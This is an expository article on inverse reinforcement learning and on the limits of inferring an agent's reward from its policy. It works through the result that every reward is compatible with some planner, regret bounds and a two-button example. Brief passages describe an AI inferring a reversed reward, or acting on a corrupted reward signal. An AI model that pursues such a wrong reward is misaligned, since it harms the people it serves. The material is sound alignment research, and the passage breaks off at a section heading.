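# Inferring Reward Functions from Observed Policies: Formal Models and the Limits of Identification

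## Histories, environments, policies and reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL takes the behaviour as given and searches for a reward function that explains it. Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem this way in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In a parallel field called dynamic discrete choice, economists estimate people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and treat their underlying problem as the same.

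An observer who only wants to reproduce behaviour can skip the reward and fit a model that maps situations to actions, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. But such a model can fail when the situation changes. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is hardly any record of how Danes buy cars under a low tax, so a model of their habits is little help in predicting the effect of a tax cut. Rawat and Rust describe economists who instead estimated the preferences behind those habits, then simulated how the same people would choose under other tax rates. The largest published application they know of is from Google Maps, whose developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

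People also want systems that do better than the person they learned from. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a human leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To go farther, a system has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which requires some model of the planner, the process that turns the person's reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward is easier to interpret than a policy and usually much shorter to write down. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But a wrong reward transfers as easily as a right one, and a capable optimiser will then pursue the wrong thing in places where nobody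 has checked it.

### Histories and policies

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set up the formal objects with very few assumptions. (Their own subject is a learner whose actions can steer what it learns; the notation works just as well for an observer who only watches.) An agent takes an action from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, receives an observation from a finite set $\mathcal{O}$, acts again, and so on. A *history* of length $m$ is the record

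$$h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m .$$

Every interaction lasts exactly $n$ steps. A history with all $n$ steps is a *complete history*, and $h_0$ is the empty history before the first step.

An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probability $P(o \mid h_m a, \mu)$ of the next observation, given the history so far and the action just taken. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $P(a \mid h_m, \pi)$ of the next action, given the history so far. Both probabilities can depend on any part of the history, such as an action the agent took forty steps ago.

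Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability of the whole thing:

$$P(h_m \mid \pi, \mu) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, \pi)\; P(o_i \mid h_{i-1} a_i, \mu),$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the part of $h_m$ before step $i$. The product splits into action factors, which come only from the policy, and observation factors, which come only from the environment. An observer who knows the environment can therefore divide its contribution out and look at the agent's alone.

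Definitions of a history vary slightly. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start each history with an observation instead of an action, which makes no substantive difference. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, makes a more important change by including a numerical reward at every step. This suits ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives its reward as a signal. In IRL the observer doesn't receive the rewards, and there would be little left to infer if the history included them.

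In a small example, a machine has two buttons, $x$ and $y$, and a display that shows 0 or 1. A person presses a button and reads the display, does both once more, and stops. There are two actions (the buttons), two observations (the displayed digits) and two steps. The complete history $x0y1$ means that the person pressed $x$, saw 0, pressed $y$ and saw 1. There are $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ complete histories.

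The person has to choose at five possible points: at the start, and after each of $x0$, $x1$, $y0$ and $y1$. A deterministic policy assigns one button to each point, so there are $2^5 = 32$ of them. Suppose that after every press the display shows 0 or 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ each, whichever button was pressed. Under the display-following policy, the person presses $x$ first, then presses $x$ again if the display showed 0 and $y$ if it showed 1. The product formula gives $x0x1$ a probability of $1 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. The histories $x0x0$, $x1y0$ and $x1y1$ also get $\tfrac14$ each, and the other twelve get zero.

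A policy in this sense includes more than most people mean by behaviour. The display-following policy has entries for $y0$ and $y1$, even though someone who always opens with $x$ never reaches either. Christiano likewise describes the complete human policy as a lookup table with an entry for every sequence of observations the person could have made. Nobody has such a table for a real human, and most of its entries would be for situations no human will ever face.

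### Two types of reward function

Armstrong and colleagues define a reward function as a map $R : \mathcal{H}_n \to \mathbb{R}$ from the set of complete histories $\mathcal{H}_n$ to the real numbers, so the whole run gets one score at the end. Other authors call this a *return function* and reserve "reward" for a score given at each step.

Going from step rewards to a return function is easy: add them up, perhaps with smaller weights for later steps. Bowling and colleagues give the way back. Let $u$ be a score for every history, partial ones included, with $u(h_0) = 0$. Pay the agent at each step the change in the score,

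$$r(a_i o_i ; h_{i-1}) = u(h_i) - u(h_{i-1}).$$

The sum of these per-step rewards is $u(h_n)$, the score of the complete history, because the intermediate terms cancel. If only complete histories have scores, the partial ones can therefore be assigned any numbers. For example, if the return is 1 when the two presses are the same and 0 otherwise, the history $x0x1$ has a return of 1. Setting $u(x0) = 0$ gives rewards of 0 and then 1, while setting $u(x0) = 100$ gives 100 and then $-99$. The choice doesn't change the total for any complete history, so a return function determines that total but not how it is divided among the steps.

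A drawback of this conversion is that the reward at each step may depend on everything that came before. Most practical methods are designed for a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current step alone, and a Markov reward cannot express every goal, including the same-button goal. Whichever button is pressed first, $x$ or $y$, pressing it again must give a higher reward than pressing the other. A reward that depends only on the second press and the display that follows it cannot do this for both $x$ and $y$, even if later steps are given less weight.

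Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition under which a Markov reward can represent a preference between probability distributions over histories. The preference must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), under which it amounts to maximising the expected value of some score $u$. It must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. This axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. Such a factor can shrink a preference but never reverse it, so no Markov reward can represent the same-button goal, which needs a reversal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) had earlier proved that, for some environments and some goals stated as sets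 of acceptable policies, no Markov reward works.

How much the restriction to single-step rewards matters for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) depends on whether people have goals about how their actions at different times relate, and some plainly do. Keeping a promise, for example, is a goal about whether a later action fits an earlier one. An observer who considers only rewards for single steps will not find this goal, however good the data, unless the description of the current situation includes the promise.

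Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until it is tied to a preference. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, doubling every score $u$ and adding 3 leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. So even in the best case, an agent's reward is a family of functions that differ in scale and zero point.

### States as summaries of histories

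Histories get long quickly, and most work in the field replaces them with states. A state is a summary: a map $\phi$ takes each history $h$ to a state $s = \phi(h)$, and many histories may share one. The summary is good enough if the next state depends on the history only through the current state. In symbols,

$$P(s' \mid h, a) = P(s' \mid \tilde h, a) \quad \text{whenever } \phi(h) = \phi(\tilde h).$$

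An environment with such a summary is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount rate $\gamma$. A policy in an MDP needs one entry per state instead of one per history. Armstrong and Mindermann write MDP/R for an MDP without its reward function, which is what an IRL observer typically has. Some authors, including Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also let the reward depend on the next state.

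Hutter gives examples of when this works. Chess against an opponent who never changes strategy is already an MDP. Classical physics is approximately an MDP if the state contains the two most recent snapshots of the system. When the agent cannot see everything, its probabilities over what it cannot see can serve as the state. He also says most interesting real-world problems are not Markov as they stand. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, starts with the general history-dependent environment and then adds an assumption to get the MDP. Most methods still depend on assumptions of this kind.

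By choosing a state space, an IRL observer rules out some rewards before seeing any behaviour. Hutter's full condition requires that two histories sharing a state lead to the same distribution of next states and rewards. He proves that when this condition holds, the MDP has the same values and optimal policies as the original problem. But an observer who does not know the reward can check only the part about next states. On the two-button machine, the display is a fair coin whichever button is pressed, so a single state is enough to predict its distribution exactly. That single state cannot represent a wish to match the display or to press the same button twice. Data on how the environment behaves will not settle the choice of states, because, as *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes, many different summaries may make the same environment Markov.

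The safe option is to let the state be the whole history. Armstrong and Mindermann state their results for MDPs and use this construction to extend them to environments that are not Markov. The two-button machine then has $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ states: the start, four partial histories and sixteen complete ones. Any reward on complete histories becomes a Markov reward in this larger MDP, because the last step can give the reward $R(h_n)$. A theorem that holds for every finite MDP therefore also holds for finite histories.

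In an MDP whose states are full histories, no state ever recurs, because each step makes the history longer. Hutter points out that a learner therefore can't estimate anything by counting how often a history occurs. IRL has a similar problem. If an agent moves among ten states for a thousand steps, an observer sees it make the same choices many times. If every history is its own state, the observer sees each choice at most once per run and has to restart the agent to see it again, which is impossible with a person. Treating two moments in a person's life as the same state assumes that the differences between them are irrelevant to that person, and without this assumption the observer has very little to count.

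### Value, discount rate and regret

The *value* of a policy is the reward it earns on average. For a reward on complete histories, starting from $h_m$,

$$V_R^{\pi}(h_m) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \mu)\, R(h_n).$$

For step rewards in an MDP that runs for ever, the usual definition is

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi \right], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

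The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much less a later reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite over an infinite run. When runs have a fixed length, discounting is optional, and a return function can include it because the total already reflects the weight of each step.

Write $V_R^*$ for the value of the best policy for $R$. The *regret* of a policy is what it loses by comparison:

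$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}.$$

In IRL, we measure the damage from a wrong inference by taking the best policy for the inferred reward and calculating its regret under the true one. Suppose the person at the machine wants the second press to match the display ($x$ for 0, $y$ for 1), with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The display-following policy has value 1. Now suppose the observer wrongly concludes that the person wants to press the same button twice, and builds a helper that always presses $x$. The helper matches the display half the time, so its value under the true reward is $\tfrac12$ and its regret is $\tfrac12$. A helper whose second press never matched the display would have a regret of 1, the worst possible.

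An observer can infer the wrong reward function and still build a helper with zero regret, for example by inferring the display-matching reward multiplied by five. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that finding the unique true reward is often unnecessary, because all the candidates may lead to the same result in the application at hand. Whether they do depends on the environment in which the helper will act, which may differ from the one where the observer watched the person.

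### One run, the distribution of runs, and the whole policy

"Observing the agent's behaviour" can mean several things. Ng and Russell treated the case where the observer knows the entire policy separately from the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of observed runs. An intermediate case is knowing the distribution of runs, which an observer would learn by watching an unlimited number of runs from the same starting point in the same environment.

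Suppose the person at the machine follows the display-following policy, and the observer knows that the policy is deterministic. From one run, such as $x0x1$, the observer learns the choice at the start and the choice after $x0$. The other three of the five choices could be anything, so $2^3 = 8$ policies remain. Over many runs, the first display will eventually be a 1, and the observer will also learn the choice after $x1$. The observer can't learn what the person would do after $y0$ or $y1$ from any number of runs.

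| What the observer has | Choices revealed (of 5) | Deterministic policies left (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 2 | 8 |
| The distribution of runs | 3 | 4 |
| The whole policy | 5 | 1 |

If the person may choose at random, the observer learns even less from a single run, only that the two presses in it had some chance of happening. But someone who opens with $x$ on some days and $y$ on others will eventually visit all five points, and then the distribution of runs determines the whole policy. In general, it determines the policy at every history that has positive probability, because the observer can divide the probability of "this history, then this action" by the probability of the history. At any other history both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

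The gap between the decision points that exist and those a policy can reach widens quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations over ten steps, there are 349,525 decision points. One run passes through 10 of them, and all possible runs of a deterministic policy together reach at most 1,023.

All this assumes that the observer sees what the agent sees, which is often false in practice. Rawat and Rust explain that an optimal policy in an MDP almost always picks a single action in each state, while the choices in real data look random. Econometricians reconcile the two by assuming that the person knows things that the data omit, so choices that look random may be entirely predictable to someone with the full record.

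A policy's entries for situations that never come up can separate rewards that agree everywhere else. For example, a variant of the display-matching reward might reward a match after an opening $x$ and a *mismatch* after an opening $y$. Under either the original or the variant, a perfectly rational person could open with $x$ and then follow the display, producing the same distribution of runs. The optimal second press differs only after $y$. If the $x$ button jams for the first press, a helper with the wrong reward will get the second press wrong every time. The missing entries matter because acting well in new situations was a large part of the reason for wanting a reward.

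The same divide appears in more general settings. A theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies which changes to the reward leave the distribution of runs unchanged when an agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. These changes have to satisfy a condition only along the runs that the agent's own policy produces. A stricter class of changes satisfies the condition for every policy, and the two classes differ in what they allow where the agent does not go.

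Armstrong and Mindermann make the most generous assumption about the observer, that it knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly. Such an observer can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing from watching longer. Any remaining uncertainty about the reward is therefore not caused by a lack of data.

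## When a planner and a reward are compatible with a policy

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy still has to work out how much of it comes from what the agent wants and how much from how the agent plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it, since both would produce the same behaviour.

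Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor, separate wanting from planning with one definition. A *planner* is a function

$$p : \mathcal{R} \to \Pi$$

from the set of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ to the set of policies $\Pi$. Given a reward, it returns the policy that an agent with that reward would follow. All of the agent's rationality goes into $p$, and so do its biases, its forgetfulness and its false beliefs about the environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the same thing a behavioural model.

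A fully rational planner returns a policy that maximises expected total reward, while a greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Shah and colleagues simulated several planners that behave more like humans, on a grid with good and bad squares. Their "naive" agent heads for a large reward but gives in to temptation when it passes a smaller one, and stays there. Their "sophisticated" agent has the same weakness but anticipates it, and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.

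A pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi .$$

Armstrong and Mindermann also call such a pair a decomposition of the policy. A planner outputs a policy for every reward, including rewards the agent doesn't have, so it also determines what the same person would do if they wanted the opposite. The observer sees only one of these policies and has to guess both the planner and the reward that produced it.

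### Ties and noise

The definition assumes that a planner returns exactly one policy, but "do whatever is best" often allows several. Suppose the person at the two-button machine wants the second press to match the display. Only one second press is best at each point, but both opening presses are equally good. So two of the 32 deterministic policies are optimal at every decision point, and under the zero reward all 32 are.

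A tie-breaking rule, such as pressing $x$ whenever actions are tied, turns optimality back into an ordinary planner. Skalse and Abate prefer to record only which actions an optimal policy takes in each state and ignore the exact probabilities of tied actions, because we would not normally expect those to carry information about the reward.

Which rewards are compatible with a policy depends on how the agent is assumed to choose between equally good actions. If the observer accepts any policy that takes only optimal actions, the zero reward is compatible with every policy, so even an observer who is certain that the agent is rational can't rule out that it wants nothing. If the observer assumes that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, the zero reward is compatible only with an agent that takes every action some of the time in every state. Under the press-$x$ rule, the zero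 reward is compatible only with an agent that always presses $x$.

A noisy planner returns probabilities of actions. If the observer knows the agent's action probabilities exactly, compatibility is still the equation $p(R) = \pi$. If the observer has only a finite set of recorded runs $\tau$, $\pi$ is not known exactly, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the *degree* of compatibility by the likelihood $P(\tau \mid p(R))$, the probability of seeing those runs if the planner-reward pair were correct. The environment contributes the same factors to this likelihood for every pair, so only the action probabilities affect how pairs compare.

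Suppose a planner always opens with $x$ and then makes the best second press for its reward nine times out of ten. The run $x0x1$ has an action probability of 0.9 if the person wants to match the display or to press the same button twice, and 0.1 if the person wants to mismatch the display. The run $x1y0$ has an action probability of 0.9 for matching and 0.1 for pressing the same button twice. Ten runs like that favour matching over pressing the same button by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, to 1.

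This is overwhelming evidence about the reward only if the assumed planner is right. If the person instead makes the *worst* second press nine times out of ten, the same ten runs favour the same-button goal over matching by 3.5 billion to 1.

### Every reward fits every policy

The central theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward.

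The argument doesn't depend on the structure of rewards or policies. It holds for step rewards in an MDP, for the rewards on complete histories that Armstrong and colleagues use, and for both deterministic and stochastic policies. With finite data it also applies to likelihoods, so for any reward, some planner makes the recorded actions as probable as any explanation could.

Banning planners that ignore their input doesn't help much, even though an agent whose goals have no effect on its behaviour hardly has goals. Consider a planner that returns the observed policy $\pi$ for one reward $R$ and is perfectly rational for every other reward. Its output depends heavily on its input, but it is still compatible with $\pi$ when paired with $R$. So a ban has to exclude a huge number of planners besides the constant one, and it needs some reason for excluding them.

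An observer who sees an agent follow $\pi$ can eliminate the planners that never return $\pi$, whatever the reward. Every other planner remains possible, and so does every reward.

The problem also arises with explanations that are not contrived. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a simple agent that starts by pressing one button and changes to a second, or back again, each time an outsider presses a switch. One account is that the agent likes the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Another is that it really likes the second button and the switch frees it from annoying social obligations. A third is that it is rational throughout and the switch changes which button it enjoys. Armstrong gives the agent's full algorithm, and all three accounts fit it.

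A commenter on the post replied that if nobody built the agent out of a planner and a reward, then none of the decompositions is "true", though some are more useful than others. I think this is right about the word "true", but it does not solve the practical problem. A helper that accepts the first account will leave the switch alone, while one that accepts the second will press it, and the commenter grants that measuring usefulness requires assumptions of its own.

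### Degenerate pairs and negated pairs

Some compatible pairs can be built mechanically from any deterministic policy, without knowing anything else about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the three most important ones.

The *indifferent* pair consists of the constant planner from the proof and the zero reward. It describes an agent that has no preferences and would behave the same way under any reward.

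The *greedy* pair puts everything into the reward. Let

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and let $p_g$ be the greedy planner. In each state, the action with the highest immediate reward is the one that $\pi$ takes, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. A fully rational planner gives the same policy, because following $\pi$ earns the maximum reward at every step and no amount of foresight can improve on that. (If rewards apply only to complete histories, there is no immediate reward for a greedy planner to look at. We can then give each complete history a score equal to the number of steps that agree with $\pi$, and pair it with the rational planner.)

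The *negated greedy* pair comes from turning both parts upside down. For any planner $p$, define its negation by

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R).$$

If $p$ picks the best actions for a reward, $-p$ picks the worst. Applying $-p_g$ to $-R_\pi$ gives $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$, because the two minus signs cancel. On this account, the agent dislikes everything it does and always chooses the action it likes least.

The cancellation works for every compatible pair. If $p(R) = \pi$, then

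$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi .$$

So if a psychologist found the right account of a person, with realistic goals and a detailed list of biases, there would also be a second account, with all the goals reversed and a planner that works against the reversed goals. This second account would predict the person's behaviour exactly as well, but its reward function would assign the highest reward to the worst possible outcomes.

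On the two-button machine, five explanations of the display-following policy lead to very different helpers:

| Planner | Reward | The person, on this account | What a helper maximising the reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, opens with $x$ | Matching the display | Wants a match and gets it | Matches the display |
| Negation of that planner | Minus the matching reward | Wants to avoid a match and always fails | Avoids a match |
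| Indifferent | Zero | Wants nothing | Anything at all |
| Greedy | $R_\pi$ | Wants to press exactly these buttons | Copies the person |
| Negated greedy | $-R_\pi$ | Wants to press the other button each time | Presses the other button each time |

The helper in the fourth row never does anything harmful that the person would not have done, but it also never does any better, because it treats every mistake the person makes as one of the person's goals. For a realistic human policy, the pairs in the last three rows tend to be among the simplest available, so they usually can't be discarded as too complicated.

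### Counting planners on the two-button machine

The theorem shows that each reward has at least one planner that fits it, but not how many do. Perhaps most planners fit one reward and not another. With a small set of rewards, we can count the planners that fit each one.

Let the candidates be the *matching* reward, the *same-button* reward and a *mismatching* reward, which is 1 when the second press doesn't match the display and 0 when it does. A planner assigns one of the 32 deterministic policies to each candidate, so there are

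$$32 \times 32 \times 32 = 32{,}768$$

planners. The observer knows that the person follows the display-following policy $\pi$. If the person has the matching reward, the planner must send that reward to $\pi$, and it can do anything with the other two, which leaves $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ planners. The count for the mismatching reward is also 1,024, and so is the count for the same-button reward.

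Now suppose the observer starts with some beliefs about the reward and, independently, considers all planners equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R \mid \pi) \propto P(R) \times \frac{1{,}024}{32{,}768} = \frac{P(R)}{32}.$$

The factor of $\tfrac{1}{32}$ is the same for all three rewards, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. An observer who was 70% confident in the matching reward is still 70% confident after learning everything about the person's behaviour.

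The observer does learn something about planners, because the observation eliminates the 29,791 of the 32,768 that don't return $\pi$ for any of the three rewards. Of the rest, 2,883 return it for one reward, 93 for two, and one, the indifferent planner, for all three. If the three rewards were equally likely to begin with, the indifferent planner's probability goes up by a factor of 32, more than that of any other planner. But the observer mainly learns about combinations of planner and reward, such as "if the person wants to mismatch the display, they are very bad at it". Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that observation can narrow down the pair $(p,R)$ but not $R$ alone.

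With $N$ policies and $k$ rewards, there are $N^k$ planners. For any given reward, $N^{k-1}$ of them produce the observed policy, which is a fraction $1/N$ of the total. With infinitely many rewards, the probability that a planner produces the observed policy for a given reward is still $1/N$ if the observer treats the planner's output for each reward as an independent random draw from all the policies.

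Nobody thinks real planners look like this. A uniform prior treats the way a person would pursue one goal as unrelated to the way they would pursue another, and makes success at any goal a matter of luck. But a much milder symmetry is enough to hide the *sign* of the reward. Suppose only that the observer considers each planner $p$ exactly as likely as its negation $-p$. Every planner that sends $R$ to $\pi$ has a negation that sends $-R$ to $\pi$, and the two are equally probable, so

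$$P(\pi \mid R) = P(\pi \mid -R).$$

Even detailed knowledge of human memory, habits and attention would not change the observer's odds between $R$ and $-R$. Those odds change only if the observer believes that people are more likely to promote their goals than to sabotage them.

### How much a wrong reward can cost

Every reward is compatible with the observed policy, so the candidates include both a reward and its negative. Acting on the wrong one can do severe damage, and a short calculation gives a lower bound on that damage.

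Let a helper follow some policy $\sigma$ in an environment, which may differ from the one where the observer watched the person. Reversing the sign of a reward reverses the sign of every value, so $V_{-R}^{\sigma} = -V_R^{\sigma}$. The helper's regrets under the two rewards therefore add up to

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, -R) = \left(V_R^* - V_R^{\sigma}\right) + \left(V_{-R}^* + V_R^{\sigma}\right) = V_R^* + V_{-R}^* .$$

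The sum of the two regrets does not depend on $\sigma$, so whatever the helper does, at least one of them must be at least half of that sum.

The sum has a simple meaning. The best policy for $-R$ is the worst policy for $R$, so $V_R^* + V_{-R}^*$ is the gap between the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve under $R$. This gap is also the largest regret that any policy could have under $R$. Now choose the reward for which the gap is widest. The helper's worst-case regret is at least half that gap, which gives

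$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac12 \max_{\sigma'} \max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R).$$

Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The bound requires a set of rewards that contains $-R$ whenever it contains $R$ and that is bounded, since otherwise the maxima might not exist. Armstrong and Mindermann use all rewards between $-1$ and 1. Observing the person doesn't improve the bound, because every reward is compatible with the observations and the worst case still ranges over all of them.

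On the two-button machine, a helper that follows the display has a regret of 0 if the person wants a match and 1 if the person wants a mismatch. A helper that always presses $x$ has a regret of $\tfrac12$ in both cases, and no helper can keep both regrets below $\tfrac12$.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) first proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for a slightly different setting. Their agent sees a reward signal that may be wrong, for example because standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor. A corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the one that the robot sees. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the mirror image of $R$ is $1 - R$ instead of $-R$. If any corruption is possible, then for every true reward and corruption there is another corruption that makes the mirror-image reward look the same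 to the robot. The robot's total rewards under the two hypotheses add up to the number of steps, and the half-maximal bound follows as above. Even if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the cake reward might be the corrupt one.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge the parallel. In their version, the planner corrupts the optimal policy to produce the observed one.

For many helpers, the worst-case regret is the full maximum rather than half of it. Suppose rewards can lie anywhere between $-1$ and $1$ and can depend on the action, every state offers at least two actions, and the helper's policy is deterministic. One possible reward gives $-1$ to the helper's action in each state and $+1$ to every other action. Under this reward, the helper gets the lowest possible total and some other policy gets the highest, so the helper's regret is the maximum. This is true even of a helper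 that copies the person exactly, for which the reward is $1 - 2R_\pi$. The negated greedy planner makes that reward compatible with the person's behaviour.

A helper can do better by choosing at random. In a single decision between two buttons, with rewards between $-1$ and 1, a fair coin toss has a regret of at most 1, where the maximum is 2. This meets the bound exactly, so in general we cannot prove a bound lower than half the maximum regret. The guarantee is still of little use to the person, because a coin toss ignores what they want.

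These are worst-case results. An observer with good reasons to expect ordinary human goals can choose a policy that does well on average, and might rarely encounter the worst case. But while the planner is unrestricted, those reasons must all come from outside the observed behaviour, so the observer could have acted on them just as well without watching anyone.

### Watching the agent in more environments

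Observing behavior in a wider range of situations might expose a false explanation. For example, a person who is good at getting coffee in one building should also be good at it in another, while someone who only has a reflex to turn left should not.

To consider several environments at once, Shah and colleagues let the planner take two inputs, a description $w$ of the environment and a reward $r$. If the observer knows the agent's policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ in environments $w_1, \dots, w_k$, then for any reward $r'$ we can define a planner by

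$$D'(w_i, r') = \pi_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

This is the constant planner again, now with a list that has one entry per environment. Each new environment adds an entry but doesn't rule out any reward.

The result also follows directly from the original theorem. The $k$ smaller environments can be combined into one large environment, where the agent starts in one of them at random and observes which one it is in. The agent's policies in the smaller environments together make up a single policy in the large one. By the theorem, every reward is compatible with that policy.

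Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this ambiguity with two better-known kinds, which they take from Amin and Singh (2016). The first comes from changes to the reward, such as adding a constant, that no optimal agent's behaviour could reveal. The second arises when the observer has seen optimal behaviour in too few environments. Observing more environments helps in that case because the assumption of optimality connects what the agent does in one environment to what it does in another, a connection that is missing when the planner is unrestricted.

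Shah and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the demonstrator uses the same planning algorithm in sufficiently similar environments, and they enforce this by looking for a simple planner. They consider this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. However, it does exclude planners that are just long lists of unrelated policies.

No number of environments can distinguish a planner and reward from their negations. If a demonstrator maximises $r^*$ in every environment, an algorithm that minimises $-r^*$ behaves identically. To tell them apart, Shah and colleagues had to assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

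### The objection that the theorem is trivial

The proof is only one line long, and reviewers questioned the paper's contribution when Armstrong and Mindermann submitted it to NeurIPS in 2018. One reviewer saw little novelty in the regret result, since the planner plays the same role as the corruption function of Everitt and colleagues, and advised them to give it less emphasis. Another said that the ambiguity of rewards was already well known and that existing methods perform well enough despite it. Everitt and colleagues had called their own version "not surprising", since if every corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one.

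In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader objected more directly that although the theorem shows that inference needs assumptions, we have plenty of natural ones to choose from. That morning, for example, he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that a single observation like this is enough to reject the reward functions under which he wanted to stab himself.

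The sandwich does count as evidence, provided the observer assumes that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want. In the two-button machine, the observer can make a similar assumption by considering only planners that return a policy with a value above zero for each of the three rewards. For each reward, 8 of the 32 policies have a value of zero, so 24 remain and there are $24^3 = 13{,}824$ such planners. The display-following policy has a value of 1 under the matching reward, $\tfrac12$ under the same-button reward and 0 under the mismatching reward. None of these planners returns it for the mismatching reward, so an observer who sees this policy can rule that reward out.

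However, 576 planners still fit the matching reward and another 576 fit the same-button reward. Assuming that the person never fails completely rules out the worst mistake, but it gives the observer no new information about which of the other two goals the person has.

Armstrong replied to the reader that any particular reward is easy to reject, but that there are a great many others, and a few obvious constraints won't narrow them down to a safe or reasonable one. He also said that nobody had yet stated the natural assumptions in enough detail to make IRL work. Another commenter worried about getting those assumptions wrong. Suppose we assume that human behaviour is better than random at achieving human goals, but our actions are in fact making a dystopia more likely. An AI that relied on this assumption might conclude that we want a dystopia.

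The reader was not convinced, and expected simple constraints on a large data set to remove most of the ambiguity. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it applies only when there are no constraints. How much constraints help depends on which ones are used. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Evans and colleagues' work, which recovered people's restaurant preferences fairly well while allowing for only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann find this success unsurprising because the six planners were chosen in advance. Even there, some of the conclusions had the form "either the choices are very noisy or the agent is naive", because a reward that differs little between restaurants produces much the same behaviour as a noisy planner.

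The theorem rules out a method that many machine-learning researchers would find attractive, in which a flexible model learns the planner and the reward together without any assumptions about human psychology. Shah and colleagues took up this idea, and they describe it as failing before any experiment begins. More data or a larger network won't solve the problem.

Machine learning researchers usually test a model by measuring how well it predicts new data. This test can show that a planner-reward pair is incompatible with the policy, but it cannot distinguish between compatible pairs, because they all make the same predictions about the agent in every situation. A pair can therefore pass the test perfectly even if its reward is the opposite of the agent's true reward.

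## Which rewards fit when the planner is known

An observer who allows every possible planner cannot rule out any reward. Most work in IRL avoids this by choosing one planner in advance and asking which rewards that planner would turn into the observed policy. Infinitely many rewards still fit, but for the three most common planners we can state exactly what those rewards have in common. This section assumes that the chosen planner is correct.

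### Three planners

For a reward $R$ in an MDP, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally from then on:

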